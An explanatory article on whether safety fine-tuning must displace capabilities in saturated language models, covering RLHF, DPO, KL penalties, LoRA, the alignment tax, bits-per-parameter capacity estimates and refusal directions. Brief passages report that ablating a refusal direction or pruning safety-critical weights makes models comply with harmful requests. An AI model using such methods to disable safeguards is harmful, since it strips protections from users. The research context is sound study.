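# Must safety fine-tuning displace existing capabilities in saturated networks?

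## What safety fine-tuning changes, and what it would mean for a network to be full

Safety fine-tuning trains a language model further so that it refuses harmful requests and follows rules of conduct. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its abilities depend on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Safety fine-tuning adjusts the same numbers. Some models score worse afterwards on reading comprehension, translation or other tasks that have little to do with safety, and researchers disagree about why.

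One explanation is that a saturated network, meaning one near its capacity, or the limit of how much it can hold, may be able to learn to refuse only by losing something else. This claim is stronger than it looks because it depends on what the training does to the weights and on what "full" means.

### How a model comes to refuse

Developers first pre-train the network by running a very large body of text through it, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make each token that actually came next more probable. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably answer questions, let alone decline them. Instruction tuning trains it to answer questions, and safety tuning trains it to decline some of them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, describes the usual order: pre-training and two further stages on raw text, then supervised fine-tuning, preference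 tuning and reinforcement learning.

The later stages of training use far less data than pre-training. For the Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of pre-training, 150 billion of mid-training, and 45 billion, under 1% of the total, for everything after that. Safety data makes up a small share of those 45 billion tokens. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the same recipe, reports 2.1 million examples in the supervised stage, of which 10,957 come from CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets. The same stage includes more than 200,000 mathematics examples, so comparing the model before and after it cannot isolate the effect of safety training. Other developers run safety training as a separate stage at the end, which makes the comparison cleaner.

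Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example answers. Mechanically, it resembles pre-training on different text, because the algorithm raises the probability of every token in each example answer. In safety data, the example answer to a harmful request is a refusal.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) works on answers that the model produces itself. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. OpenAI first ran SFT on about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked alternative answers to 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers they preferred. Finally, the language model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning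 algorithm called PPO made high-scoring answers more probable.

### KL divergence as a leash

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, and a language model that chases its scores alone may exploit its errors, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. Developers therefore penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. They measure the drift by KL divergence, which for a prompt x is

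KL = Σ π(y|x) · log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the tuned model gives answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the reference model (usually the SFT model), and the sum runs over all possible answers. The divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer. Suppose the SFT model refuses a certain harmful request 10% of the time and complies 90% of the time, and training swaps these figures. The divergence on that prompt is then 0.9 log 9 + 0.1 log(1/9), or about 1.76 in natural logarithms.

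RLHF then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known result that the ideal tuned model gives an answer a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r/β), where r is the reward. Suppose a refusal earns one point more than compliance in the example above. The ideal tuned model refuses only 23% of the time with β at 1, and about 90% of the time with β at 0.23. A firm change of behaviour therefore needs a fairly small β, unless the reward gap is large. An answer with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, because the penalty for giving it any probability is infinite. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) credits this property with blocking degenerate outputs.

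The leash restrains outputs only on the prompts in the training set, and it does not hold any weight in place. This matters a good deal for forgetting. If no training prompt asks for a French translation, nothing in the formula directly protects the network's ability to produce one.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. Rearranging the ideal solution turns the reward into β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. So Rafailov and colleagues could train directly on pairs, each with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, by minimising

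−log σ( β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Each step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is large while the model still ranks the pair wrongly and fades as it gets the order right. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is typically the refusal. People often use "RLHF" loosely for this whole family of methods, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes; strictly, DPO and RLHF are both kinds of preference fine-tuning.

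All of these methods can alter every weight, but some change far more weights than others. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) compares models before and after each stage. Reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged. DPO updates were also sparse. Differences in learning rate may explain some of the gap, because a change too small for the computer's number format leaves the weight unchanged. In tuning Olmo 3, *WildTrace* (2026) used a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT and one 80 times smaller, 10⁻⁶, for both DPO and reinforcement learning.

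### Low-rank adaptation

Developers can also restrict the update by design. The most common way is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper. They freeze each original weight matrix W and train two thin matrices, B and A, whose product they add to it:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

The rank r is the number of independent directions in which the update can change the matrix, and α is a constant that scales the update. B starts at zero, so the adapted model initially behaves exactly like the original.

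A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16,777,216 weights. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the number of trainable parameters in an adapter as r × (inputs + outputs), where r is the rank. For this matrix, a rank-1 adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters, or one for every 2,048 weights in the full matrix. At rank 8, a common setting, it has 65,536.

Training only a few parameters can still change many weights. The product BA is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, and adding it to W will usually change nearly every entry, though at rank 1 every row of changes is a multiple of the same row. Reinforcement learning tends to change only a minority of the weights, but *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* reports that those changes are close to full rank.

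After training, a developer can merge the adapter into W or keep it separate. The merged matrix has the same shape as W, so the parameter count stays at 16,777,216 and the network gains no storage. Keeping the adapter separate raises the count to 16,785,408, but while the adapter is switched on, this protects the old skills no better than merging does, because both versions compute the same outputs, aside from rounding. With the separate version, the developer can restore the original model by removing the adapter.

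### The alignment tax

The usual name for the cost is the alignment tax. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define it as a subtraction:

tax = (score on general tests before safety training) − (score after)

A model whose score falls from 70 to 66 has an alignment tax of four points. If its score rises to 72, it has an alignment bonus of two. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, make the same subtraction, average it over several benchmarks, and call the result catastrophic forgetting. Both formulas measure only the change in score, so they give the same result whether the network ran out of capacity, the training was clumsy or the model began refusing harmless test questions.

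The phrase *alignment tax* is older than these measurements and used to have a broader meaning. Wiktionary traces it to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". The definition on the forum LessWrong still includes extra developer time and computing power as well as lost performance.

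Ouyang and colleagues helped establish the narrower sense of "alignment tax". After RLHF, their models did worse than GPT-3 on two reading comprehension tests (SQuAD and DROP), on the sentence-completion test HellaSwag, and on French-to-English translation. Mixing some of the original pre-training objective into RLHF greatly reduced these declines. This is probably the best-known example of an alignment tax. It is weak evidence about refusals, because during training the team told its labellers to put helpfulness first even when a request might be harmful.

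### Displacement and interference

Forgetting is any measured fall in an earlier ability after further training. Displacement is forgetting that was unavoidable because the network had no unused capacity for the new behaviour. Interference is forgetting caused by an update that disturbs weights or features already in use, even though the network had unused capacity elsewhere.

A toy network with two weights shows the difference. It multiplies each weight by an input and adds the results. Its two skills are to output 3 for the input (1, 0) and 5 for (0, 1), and the weights 3 and 5 do this perfectly. Now it must also output 0 for (1, 1), where it currently outputs 8. No pair of weights produces all three outputs, so learning the new one must displace at least one of the existing skills.

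Adding a third weight, which starts at zero and has an input that equals 1 only in the new case, makes a perfect solution possible: the first two weights stay at 3 and 5, and the third becomes −8. But ordinary gradient training on the new case alone won't reach that solution. All three inputs are 1, so the weights share the correction equally. Each falls by 8/3, ending at roughly 0.33, 2.33 and −2.67. This is interference, because the network performs the new behaviour exactly but loses both old skills despite having the capacity to keep them.

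Training on the old cases along with the new one would fix this. So would the method that Sun and colleagues propose, which estimates the directions that general skills depend on and removes them from each safety update. In the toy network with three weights, this leaves only the third weight free to change, and it goes to −8. The network with two weights has no free direction left, so it cannot learn the new behaviour without damaging the old. This suggests a practical test for displacement. If any way of training the same network adds the refusals and keeps the skills, the original loss was not displacement. The failure of every known method would not prove displacement, however, because a better method may still exist.

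Sun and colleagues treat interference as one of several sources of the tax, along with poor data, badly calibrated refusals and optimiser settings. Kim and colleagues go further and describe it as widely acknowledged that forgetting comes from disturbed parameters and "not simply a deficit in memory capacity". But their own experiments vary the preference data, not the capacity of the network.

*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tested this more directly by adding free capacity to each layer of very small image-generating networks, then fine-tuning them in ten cycles. Forgetting got worse with every addition, in every task. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning builds new, tangled features in the free capacity instead of adjusting the orderly ones already there. The result shows that spare capacity does not always help, but it may not carry over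 to language models, because these networks are unusually orderly and far smaller.

### Three ways to be full

"Saturated" can mean at least three things, and they do not all support the word "must".

In the first sense, a network is full when its weights hold as much information as they can, a quantity that researchers express in bits per parameter. A new fact then has to overwrite an old one, unless the network stores its existing information more compactly. Displacement follows most directly from this sense of "full".

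In the second sense of "full", the network's features are crowded. A feature is something the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers often model each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activity. A layer 4,096 numbers wide has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another. It can hold many more if they overlap a little, but each overlap adds noise. Each added feature makes its neighbours slightly less distinct, so the loss is gradual and no old feature has to disappear.

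The third sense concerns sensitivity. After long pre-training, a weight change of a given size may do more harm than it would have done earlier. This possibility is relevant to current models, since Olmo 3 7B was pre-trained on roughly 850 tokens per parameter. But a sensitive network is not necessarily full, and a smaller or better-targeted update might preserve its skills, so even severe damage of this kind is interference.

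### Four explanations and what they predict

The rival explanations differ in what they expect when developers make a model larger.

| Explanation | Claim | Prediction for a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Full network | With no spare capacity, a network can take on refusals only by losing something else. | With the same pre-training data, the cost shrinks as room appears. If the data grows in step, the cost may stay. |
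| Little room | Refusing needs so little capacity that even a nearly full network can absorb it. | Capacity costs almost nothing at any size, so a trend with size must have another cause. |
| Overlap | The cost depends on how far safety and skills share features or weights. | The cost falls where the larger model keeps the two apart, and persists where they truly share. |
| Training method | The cost comes from the data, the objective, the step size and how far training moves the model. | No fixed trend. Changing the recipe changes the cost at any given size. |

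Early studies found smaller capability losses in larger models. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) linked the small losses in large models to their lower tendency to forget. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* reports that a 2022 study from the AI company Anthropic found that RLHF hurt small models but improved those with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. The full-network explanation predicts this pattern, but we would also expect it if larger models keep their features further apart, or if the same training recipe disturbs a large model less. Comparing model sizes alone therefore cannot show which explanation is correct.

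A sharper test is to train the same network with different safety fine-tuning methods. If the network is full, every method should reduce its existing capabilities by at least some minimum amount. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) finds that existing evidence does not justify assuming that a loss of usefulness is unavoidable, and recommends measuring safety and task performance together.

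## The case that a full network must lose something

The full-network explanation rests on a counting argument:

1. A network can hold only a finite amount of information.
2. Pre-training has used up that capacity.
3. Refusing harmful requests takes information that the network does not yet hold.
4. Safety fine-tuning must therefore remove something that the network already holds.

A full hard disk works the same way. If the premises are true, the conclusion follows however developers train the network, so a sound version of the argument would justify the word "must". But it wouldn't show how much the network loses or what kind of thing it loses.

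### The limit on storage

A computer gives each weight a fixed number of bits, often 16. A network with P weights can then be in at most 2^(16P) different states. Suppose it has to learn N facts, each of which could equally well take any of T values. There are T^N possible sets of facts, and the network needs a separate state for each. If two different sets led to the same weights, the network would give the same answers in both cases and would be wrong in at least one. So

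16P ≥ N log₂ T

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) extends this bound to networks that get some facts wrong and must also learn which names and values exist. The formula counts only the uncertainty a network removes. For example, a model that narrows someone's birth city from 200 equally likely candidates to 2 has learned log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits.

Capacity is therefore finite, but trained networks stay far below this ceiling. Researchers find the practical limit by training networks on data with known information content and seeing where learning stops.

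### Two bits per parameter, or nearly four

Allen-Zhu and Li invented biographies for between 10,000 and 10 million people, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They chose nearly all of these details at random, so each biography contains about 47.6 bits of information beyond the person's name. They then trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch and used the prediction errors to calculate how much each had learned. After seeing every fact 1,000 times, the best models stored slightly more than 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. The depth and width of the network made little difference. The models could also use the facts to answer questions, not only recite them.

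Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained models on random data, which can only be learned by rote. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per token. They measured memorisation by how many fewer bits it took to encode the data with the model than without it. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure comes from models with at most 20 million parameters. They used larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, to test whether an outsider could tell which texts a model had trained on.

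Two other estimates fall on either side of Allen-Zhu and Li's figure. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the compression method and got 0.785 bits per parameter. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) searched for the smallest network that could perfectly memorise a given set of random facts, and got between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter for sets of 1,560 facts or more.

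### Why the estimates differ

The low figure has several likely causes. By Song and Ye's formula for model size, the networks they measured had only about 5,600 to 20,700 parameters. Each example contributed a single label worth about 6.8 bits, although the network also had to tell thousands of random inputs apart. Training also worked against memorisation, because strong weight decay shrank the weights and dropout switched off random parts of the network. Song and Ye describe the result as storage achieved under those conditions, not as an upper bound.

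Capacity also depends on training time. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models on each fact 100 times instead of 1,000, the models' best capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter.

The gap between 2 and 3.6 is harder to explain, and neither study isolates its cause. One plausible reason is that Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts their models learned, although the models also had to learn English sentences. Morris and colleagues counted every token, and their data contained no grammar to learn.

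Estimates of storage per parameter also depend on which parameters researchers count. Basareh and colleagues report that the network's width needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But the network also has an embedding table, with a row of weights for every person or thing in the data. In the smallest network that memorised their largest set of facts, this table accounted for 99% of the parameters. The set held 49,920 facts, or about 700,000 bits. Dividing that by the 4,617 parameters in the network's layers gives about 150 bits per parameter, far more than a weight can physically hold, so the embedding table must have stored the rest. Counting the table's parameters too gives about 2.2 bits per parameter.

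All of these figures are lower bounds, because gradient training may miss the most compact solution. They are also some way below the hardware limit, since Allen-Zhu and Li rounded trained 16-bit weights to 8 bits and lost almost no knowledge. Basareh and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on tuning. When they tuned only the learning rate and batch size, the layers had to grow faster than the number of facts. So a network at 2 bits per parameter is full only in the sense that a particular training method could fit no more in.

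### Does pre-training fill a network?

Developers train networks on more text than the networks could memorise. Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could memorise about 3.6 gigabytes, or one two-thousandth of the text.

A full network may hold more than memorised web pages. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real text, from which a network can learn general patterns as well as particular passages. To separate the two, they counted a passage as memorised only to the extent that the model compressed it better than a reference model with broader training. With small datasets, memorisation grew as they added text. Once the data exceeded the network's capacity, memorisation fell and predictions on unseen text began to improve.

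The suggested explanation is that a network without room to store each passage has to store what many passages have in common. On this account, running out of room helps a network acquire general skills by forcing it to give up details.

Song and Ye show that a network can learn a general rule without first running out of room to memorise the answers. They trained small networks on division modulo a prime number, a task that a network can solve either by memorising a table or by learning the rule. Some networks learned the rule straight away, even though their estimated capacity was more than enough for the table. Whether a network memorised first seemed to depend on which solution training reached sooner.

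The counting argument is hard to apply because the measurements don't give the size of a skill in bits. Random data have a known information content, so a plateau in the amount stored shows that the network has stopped taking in more. Nobody knows how many bits a model needs for French grammar or long division, so we cannot add up the contents of an 8-billion-parameter model and compare the total with its capacity.

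There is indirect evidence on both sides. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models, with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, on obscure factual questions. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and a related analysis found that newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size, as one would expect if models' stores of facts were near a limit. But the same study describes reasoning and instruction-following as improving quickly at a fixed size, with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matching a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023 on general tests. Developers have evidently kept fitting better skills into the same number of weights, and the flat trend in factual recall gives no sign that those skills displaced facts.

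Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the argument more directly. They trained a 6-million-parameter network on 100 billion tokens, or 17,000 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. To protect its English, they added a KL penalty on text that the original network had generated. Changing the penalty's strength only traded performance in one language for performance in the other. A network of the same size trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English.

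Marek and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch on different mixtures of English and Spanish, and no mixture produced a network that predicted both languages well. Fine-tuning cannot have caused this conflict, because these networks learned the two languages together. Long pre-training might also have made the first network more sensitive to change, but this result is good evidence that a very small network can be so full that improving one ability worsens another.

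The study is much weaker evidence about the models people use. Spanish is far more to learn than a habit of refusing, and most of the networks in the study had no more than 46 million parameters. Marek and colleagues also inferred that networks were full from their size and prediction error, without measuring stored information. When they fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on about 200,000 examples to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, the KL penalty almost eliminated the loss of performance on three tests of science and general knowledge. The model may still have been full, but these test results don't show it.

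### How much room refusals could take

Suppose a model has no spare capacity. Learning to refuse must then take up some of its existing capacity, unless the model already has everything it needs to refuse. We can make a generous upper estimate of how much by assuming that the model memorises its entire safety dataset word for word.

Take 4,000 examples of refusals, each 200 tokens long. A model that already writes fluent English can predict much of each sentence, so assume that each token contains 2 bits of new information. The whole dataset then comes to

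4,000 × 200 × 2 = 1,600,000 bits

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters holds 16 billion bits, so the refusals need 0.01% of its store. A model with 100 million parameters holds 200 million bits, and the same refusals need 0.8%. The disagreement over capacity changes these percentages but not the overall picture:

| Assumed capacity | Share of a 100-million-parameter model | Share of an 8-billion-parameter model |
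|---|---|---|
| 0.785 bits per parameter | 2.0% | 0.025% |
| 2 bits per parameter | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.44% | 0.006% |

A larger dataset makes little difference. On the same assumptions, the 10,957 CoCoNot examples in the Olmo 3 recipe would take up about 4.4 million bits, or 0.03% of the capacity of a 7-billion-parameter model at 2 bits per parameter.

The true requirement is probably much smaller. Refusals repeat the same few phrases, and a model that has learned when to refuse doesn't need to store 4,000 separate answers. Reward signals may carry even less information than example answers.

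If test scores fall in proportion to the share of its stored information that a model loses, an 8-billion-parameter model that scored 70 before safety training would score about 69.99 afterwards, a change that no ordinary benchmark could detect. The 100-million-parameter model would lose about half a point. A measured alignment tax of four points on a large model would therefore need another explanation, even if the model were completely full.

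The forced loss becomes serious only in tiny networks. At 2 bits per parameter, the refusals would fill a tenth of the storage capacity of a model with 8 million parameters, which is close to the size of the network that could not improve its Spanish without losing English.

### What a full network would give up

Even if a full network must lose something, it need not lose a skill. It could lose a partly memorized web page without doing worse on any test of reasoning or translation. The results on real text make this plausible, since those networks retained less about particular passages as they got better at predicting new ones.

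A full network might also make room by storing its existing knowledge more compactly. Basareh and colleagues gave networks facts that follow rules, such as relations that hold in both directions (if Ana is Ben's sibling, Ben is Ana's). With thorough tuning, the networks needed less width for these facts than for random ones. With limited tuning, they needed the same width for both, so they were using more space than the rule-following facts required. Such a network could, in principle, learn something new without losing anything.

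Training is not guaranteed to find such a harmless exchange. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed useful biographies with junk, using seven junk tokens for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared only 100 times in training, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20. When each appeared 1,000 times, it fell by a factor of just 1.3. The result concerns facts that a network learns alongside junk, not old facts that later training pushes out, but it suggests that repetition protects knowledge better than usefulness does. If the same holds for fine-tuning, a full model would be most likely to lose rare facts, and people might need some of them.

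Labeling the useful text, much like adding the name of its source website, cut the loss at 100 sightings from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. So the training data had a large effect on which facts the network kept, even under heavy competition for space.

### Small changes, wide damage

A defender of the full-network explanation can object that this arithmetic assumes skills are stored separately. A network spreads each skill over many weights, and each weight contributes to many skills, so there is no separate block of weights for French that safety training could leave alone. Writing 1.6 million bits of refusals into the network could therefore damage far more than 1.6 million bits of what was already there, just as changing a few characters in a compressed file can make all of it unreadable.

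The objection is right about how networks store things. Allen-Zhu and Li saw a similar effect when they rounded trained weights to 4 bits each. Four bits per weight are in principle enough for the 2 bits of knowledge per parameter that the models held, but the many small changes to the weights cut this to 0.7 bits. The models lost about two-thirds of their stored knowledge, even though rounding added no new behaviour that needed the space.

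But this defence no longer relies on the counting argument. On this account, the damage depends on which weights the update changes and by how much, not on the amount of new information. It could therefore also happen in a half-empty network, which makes it interference rather than displacement. Crowded features could make the interference worse by making safety and skills overlap, but that is a separate explanation.

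*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) compared the two possibilities by teaching a 1.5-billion-parameter model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. The places had either realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), or random codes. The model learned all the new facts in both cases. Its accuracy on real facts it already knew fell by 39 percentage points with a million realistic names, but never by more than 4 points with random codes.

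If there were about 200 equally likely countries, the million answers alone would contain about 7.6 million bits, nearly five times as much as the 4,000 refusals. The model learned them with little forgetting when the new places did not resemble the old ones. Since it learned the same number of answers in both versions, a simple shortage of space cannot explain the 39 points. The remaining loss of up to 4 points could include some displacement, although the experiment gives no particular reason to think so.

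Kaplan and colleagues also changed the training method while teaching the model real facts it did not know. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score on the facts it already knew by about 15 points. Adding a KL penalty, with an earlier copy of the model as the reference, reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. Most of the original loss was therefore avoidable in the same network, so displacement cannot have caused it.

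Some forgetting can even reverse. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a network on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. Its recall of one group of old facts collapsed and then partly returned, although those facts never appeared in the training data again. The new biographies cannot have overwritten the facts that came back. The network then lost individual facts more slowly, and that loss lasted.

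Fullness may still matter indirectly, because a network with little spare capacity probably has fewer ways to add refusals without disturbing something else. Ordinary training would then be more likely to cause damage. Consistent with this, Marek and colleagues found that among networks that predicted their pre-training text equally well, the larger ones forgot less. But the KL penalty reduced forgetting far more than extra size did. To show that refusals themselves displace skills, researchers would need to repeat the test with safety data in place of Spanish and find a loss that remains even when they train the network on refusals and everything else together from the start.

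## The case that refusing takes up very little room

The estimate of 1.6 million bits for 4,000 refusals assumed that a model memorises every answer. Supporters of the little-room explanation think a model needs far less. To refuse a harmful request, it has to recognise the harm, be able to write a refusal, and connect the two. Pre-training text contains many descriptions of crimes and many polite refusals, so a pre-trained model may lack only the connection. Safety fine-tuning would then need only enough capacity to store it.

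### What models represent before safety training

A model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Researchers can test what the activations represent by training a simple classifier on them. *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work* (2024) used such classifiers to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Their accuracy was little better than chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it, and passed 95% a few layers later. The paper concludes that models learn ethical concepts in pre-training, not in alignment. High accuracy alone doesn't establish that, because a classifier can rely on words that are common in harmful requests.

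Following one model through training gives better evidence about timing. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, examined 25 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B. The study found the directions that represent moral content by comparing activations on moral and neutral texts, then tracked them using the cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The cosine with the fully trained directions was already 0.869 after 1,000 steps of pre-training, and by the end it was 0.999. SFT then rotated the directions by about 40 degrees, and DPO and reinforcement learning hardly moved them.

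The direction that controls refusals developed differently. The pre-trained model had only a weak precursor, whose cosine with the finished refusal direction was 0.155, so post-training builds most of the feature rather than switching on an existing one. Activations vary so little along the new direction that it ranks in the lowest tenth of comparable directions. We would expect this if training put refusals where the network had spare capacity, but it doesn't prove it, since an important feature that is rarely active also varies little.

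*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared pre-trained models with their instruction-tuned versions across seven model families. It found that post-training adjusted moral distinctions the models already made rather than creating them, which supports the claim about timing.

### Connecting harm to refusal

Recognising harm and refusing seem to be separate inside a model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that activations at the last token of the user's request clustered by whether the request was harmful, while those at the end of the whole prompt, after the formatting tokens that follow the request, clustered by whether the model was going to refuse. Some harmful requests that a model failed to refuse still registered as harmful at the earlier point.

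The researchers also asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". But the researchers themselves think the refusal direction mainly triggers refusal words, so it could produce a "No" even if the model represented the request as harmful, which makes the comparison less decisive.

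*HARC* (2026) comes closest to training only the connection. This fine-tuning method couples the harmfulness and refusal directions and intervenes only in the space they span. It made models more robust without reducing their general capability or increasing over-refusal, and it balanced the three better than six other safety methods did. The directions carried over to all five model families in the study. But the method relies on directions found in models that already refuse, so its results apply to strengthening the connection, not to creating it.

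### How much of the network refusals depend on

The best-known evidence that refusal needs little room comes from Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 open chat models, ranging from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters, they found one direction that largely controlled refusal. When they suppressed it, the models answered many harmful requests, and when they strengthened it, the models refused harmless ones. One model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. A layer 4,096 numbers wide has room for 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, so a single direction is about 0.024% of the total.

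Later studies found more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified several that influence refusal independently. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), Joad, Hawasly and colleagues compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that a model cannot do. Each kind had its own direction, with typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between them. Strengthening any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the model refused. They differed mainly in how they changed the wording of the refusal. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) still describes the single-direction account as contested. The dispute makes little difference to capacity, because even 11 orthogonal directions would use only 0.27% of the dimensions in a layer of that width.

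Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, searched two Llama 2 chat models for weights that matter for safety but not for general tasks. These made up about 3% of the total. Removing them raised the attack success rate from zero to over 90%, while general performance fell only slightly.

The 3% figure is a poor measure of how much room safety needs, though people often cite it to show that safety needs little. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 3% is 210 million weights. At 2 bits each, they could store 420 million bits, over 260 times the estimate for memorising 4,000 refusals. The figure shows where safety-related behaviour is sensitive to damage, not how much information that behaviour contains. It also leaves out every weight that safety shares with general skills.

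The single direction has a similar limitation, because it doesn't show how much of the network is needed to produce it. In Olmo 3, Reblitz-Richardson traced the refusal signal back to the components that produce it. The ten most important attention heads, which move information between tokens, accounted for 45% of the measured contribution from attention, and reaching 80% took 67 heads. Other parts of the network supplied 38% of the whole signal. Much of this machinery may date from pre-training, in which case refusals would need no extra capacity for it, but the narrowness of the final direction doesn't show whether it does.

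*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a far smaller share of weights than Wei and colleagues did, between 0.0005% and 0.001%, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion. These weights help a model write harmful answers, not refuse harmful requests. Models that lost them could still recognise such requests, explain the danger and refuse.

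This result also suggests that safety training reorganises existing abilities as well as adding a connection. Harmful writing was separate from other abilities mainly in aligned models. In Olmo 3, this separation depended largely on refusals until the DPO stage, after which the researchers could impair harmful writing even when the model wasn't refusing. Reorganising existing abilities need not use more capacity, but it gives training more opportunities to disturb them.

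### Counting the bits in the training signal

Another way to estimate the room that refusals need is to calculate how much information training supplies. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines, does this for SFT and reinforcement learning.

In SFT, every token of an example answer can carry information. If the model gives the correct token a probability of p, learning which token it was supplies log₂(1/p) bits. Adding these up over the first pass through the data gives an upper limit on the number of bits the model needs to memorise the data. The article puts this at about 1 bit per token for typical datasets. At that rate, the 4,000 refusals of 200 tokens each come to 800,000 bits, half of the earlier estimate.

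In policy gradient methods, a common type of reinforcement learning, each complete answer earns a single reward. The update from that answer is

G = S × A

Here S is the change to the weights that would make the answer more probable, and A, the advantage, is a single number that measures how much better the reward was than expected. Because the model produced the answer itself, only A contains information about what the trainers want. If A can take B distinguishable values, one answer supplies at most log₂ B bits of that information. For a reward that marks answers only as right or wrong, the limit is one bit, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long.

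Feedback on whether an answer was correct gives a model at most one bit of information. The average is 0.47 bits for a model that gets the problem right 10% of the time, and zero for a model that never gets it right.

In one of the article's experiments, a model practised on about 10,000 mathematics problems and wrote 32 answers to each:

10,000 × 32 × 1 = 320,000 bits

A rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million parameters, almost ten times the number of bits it has to learn. As expected, rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning on larger datasets, low-rank adapters fell behind when they ran short of capacity.

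The same arithmetic applies to refusals. Suppose a model writes 32 answers to each of 4,000 harmful requests, and the reward records only whether it refused. Training then supplies at most 128,000 bits, or 0.0008% of what an 8-billion-parameter model can store at 2 bits per parameter. Reward models usually give graded scores. If training could distinguish 256 levels of reward, each answer would supply up to 8 bits, for a total of about 1 million bits, still under 0.01% of the model's capacity.

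These figures apply to policy gradient methods, and other kinds of reinforcement learning might extract more from each answer. They also put no limit on interference, because S can change billions of weights even when A carries a single bit.

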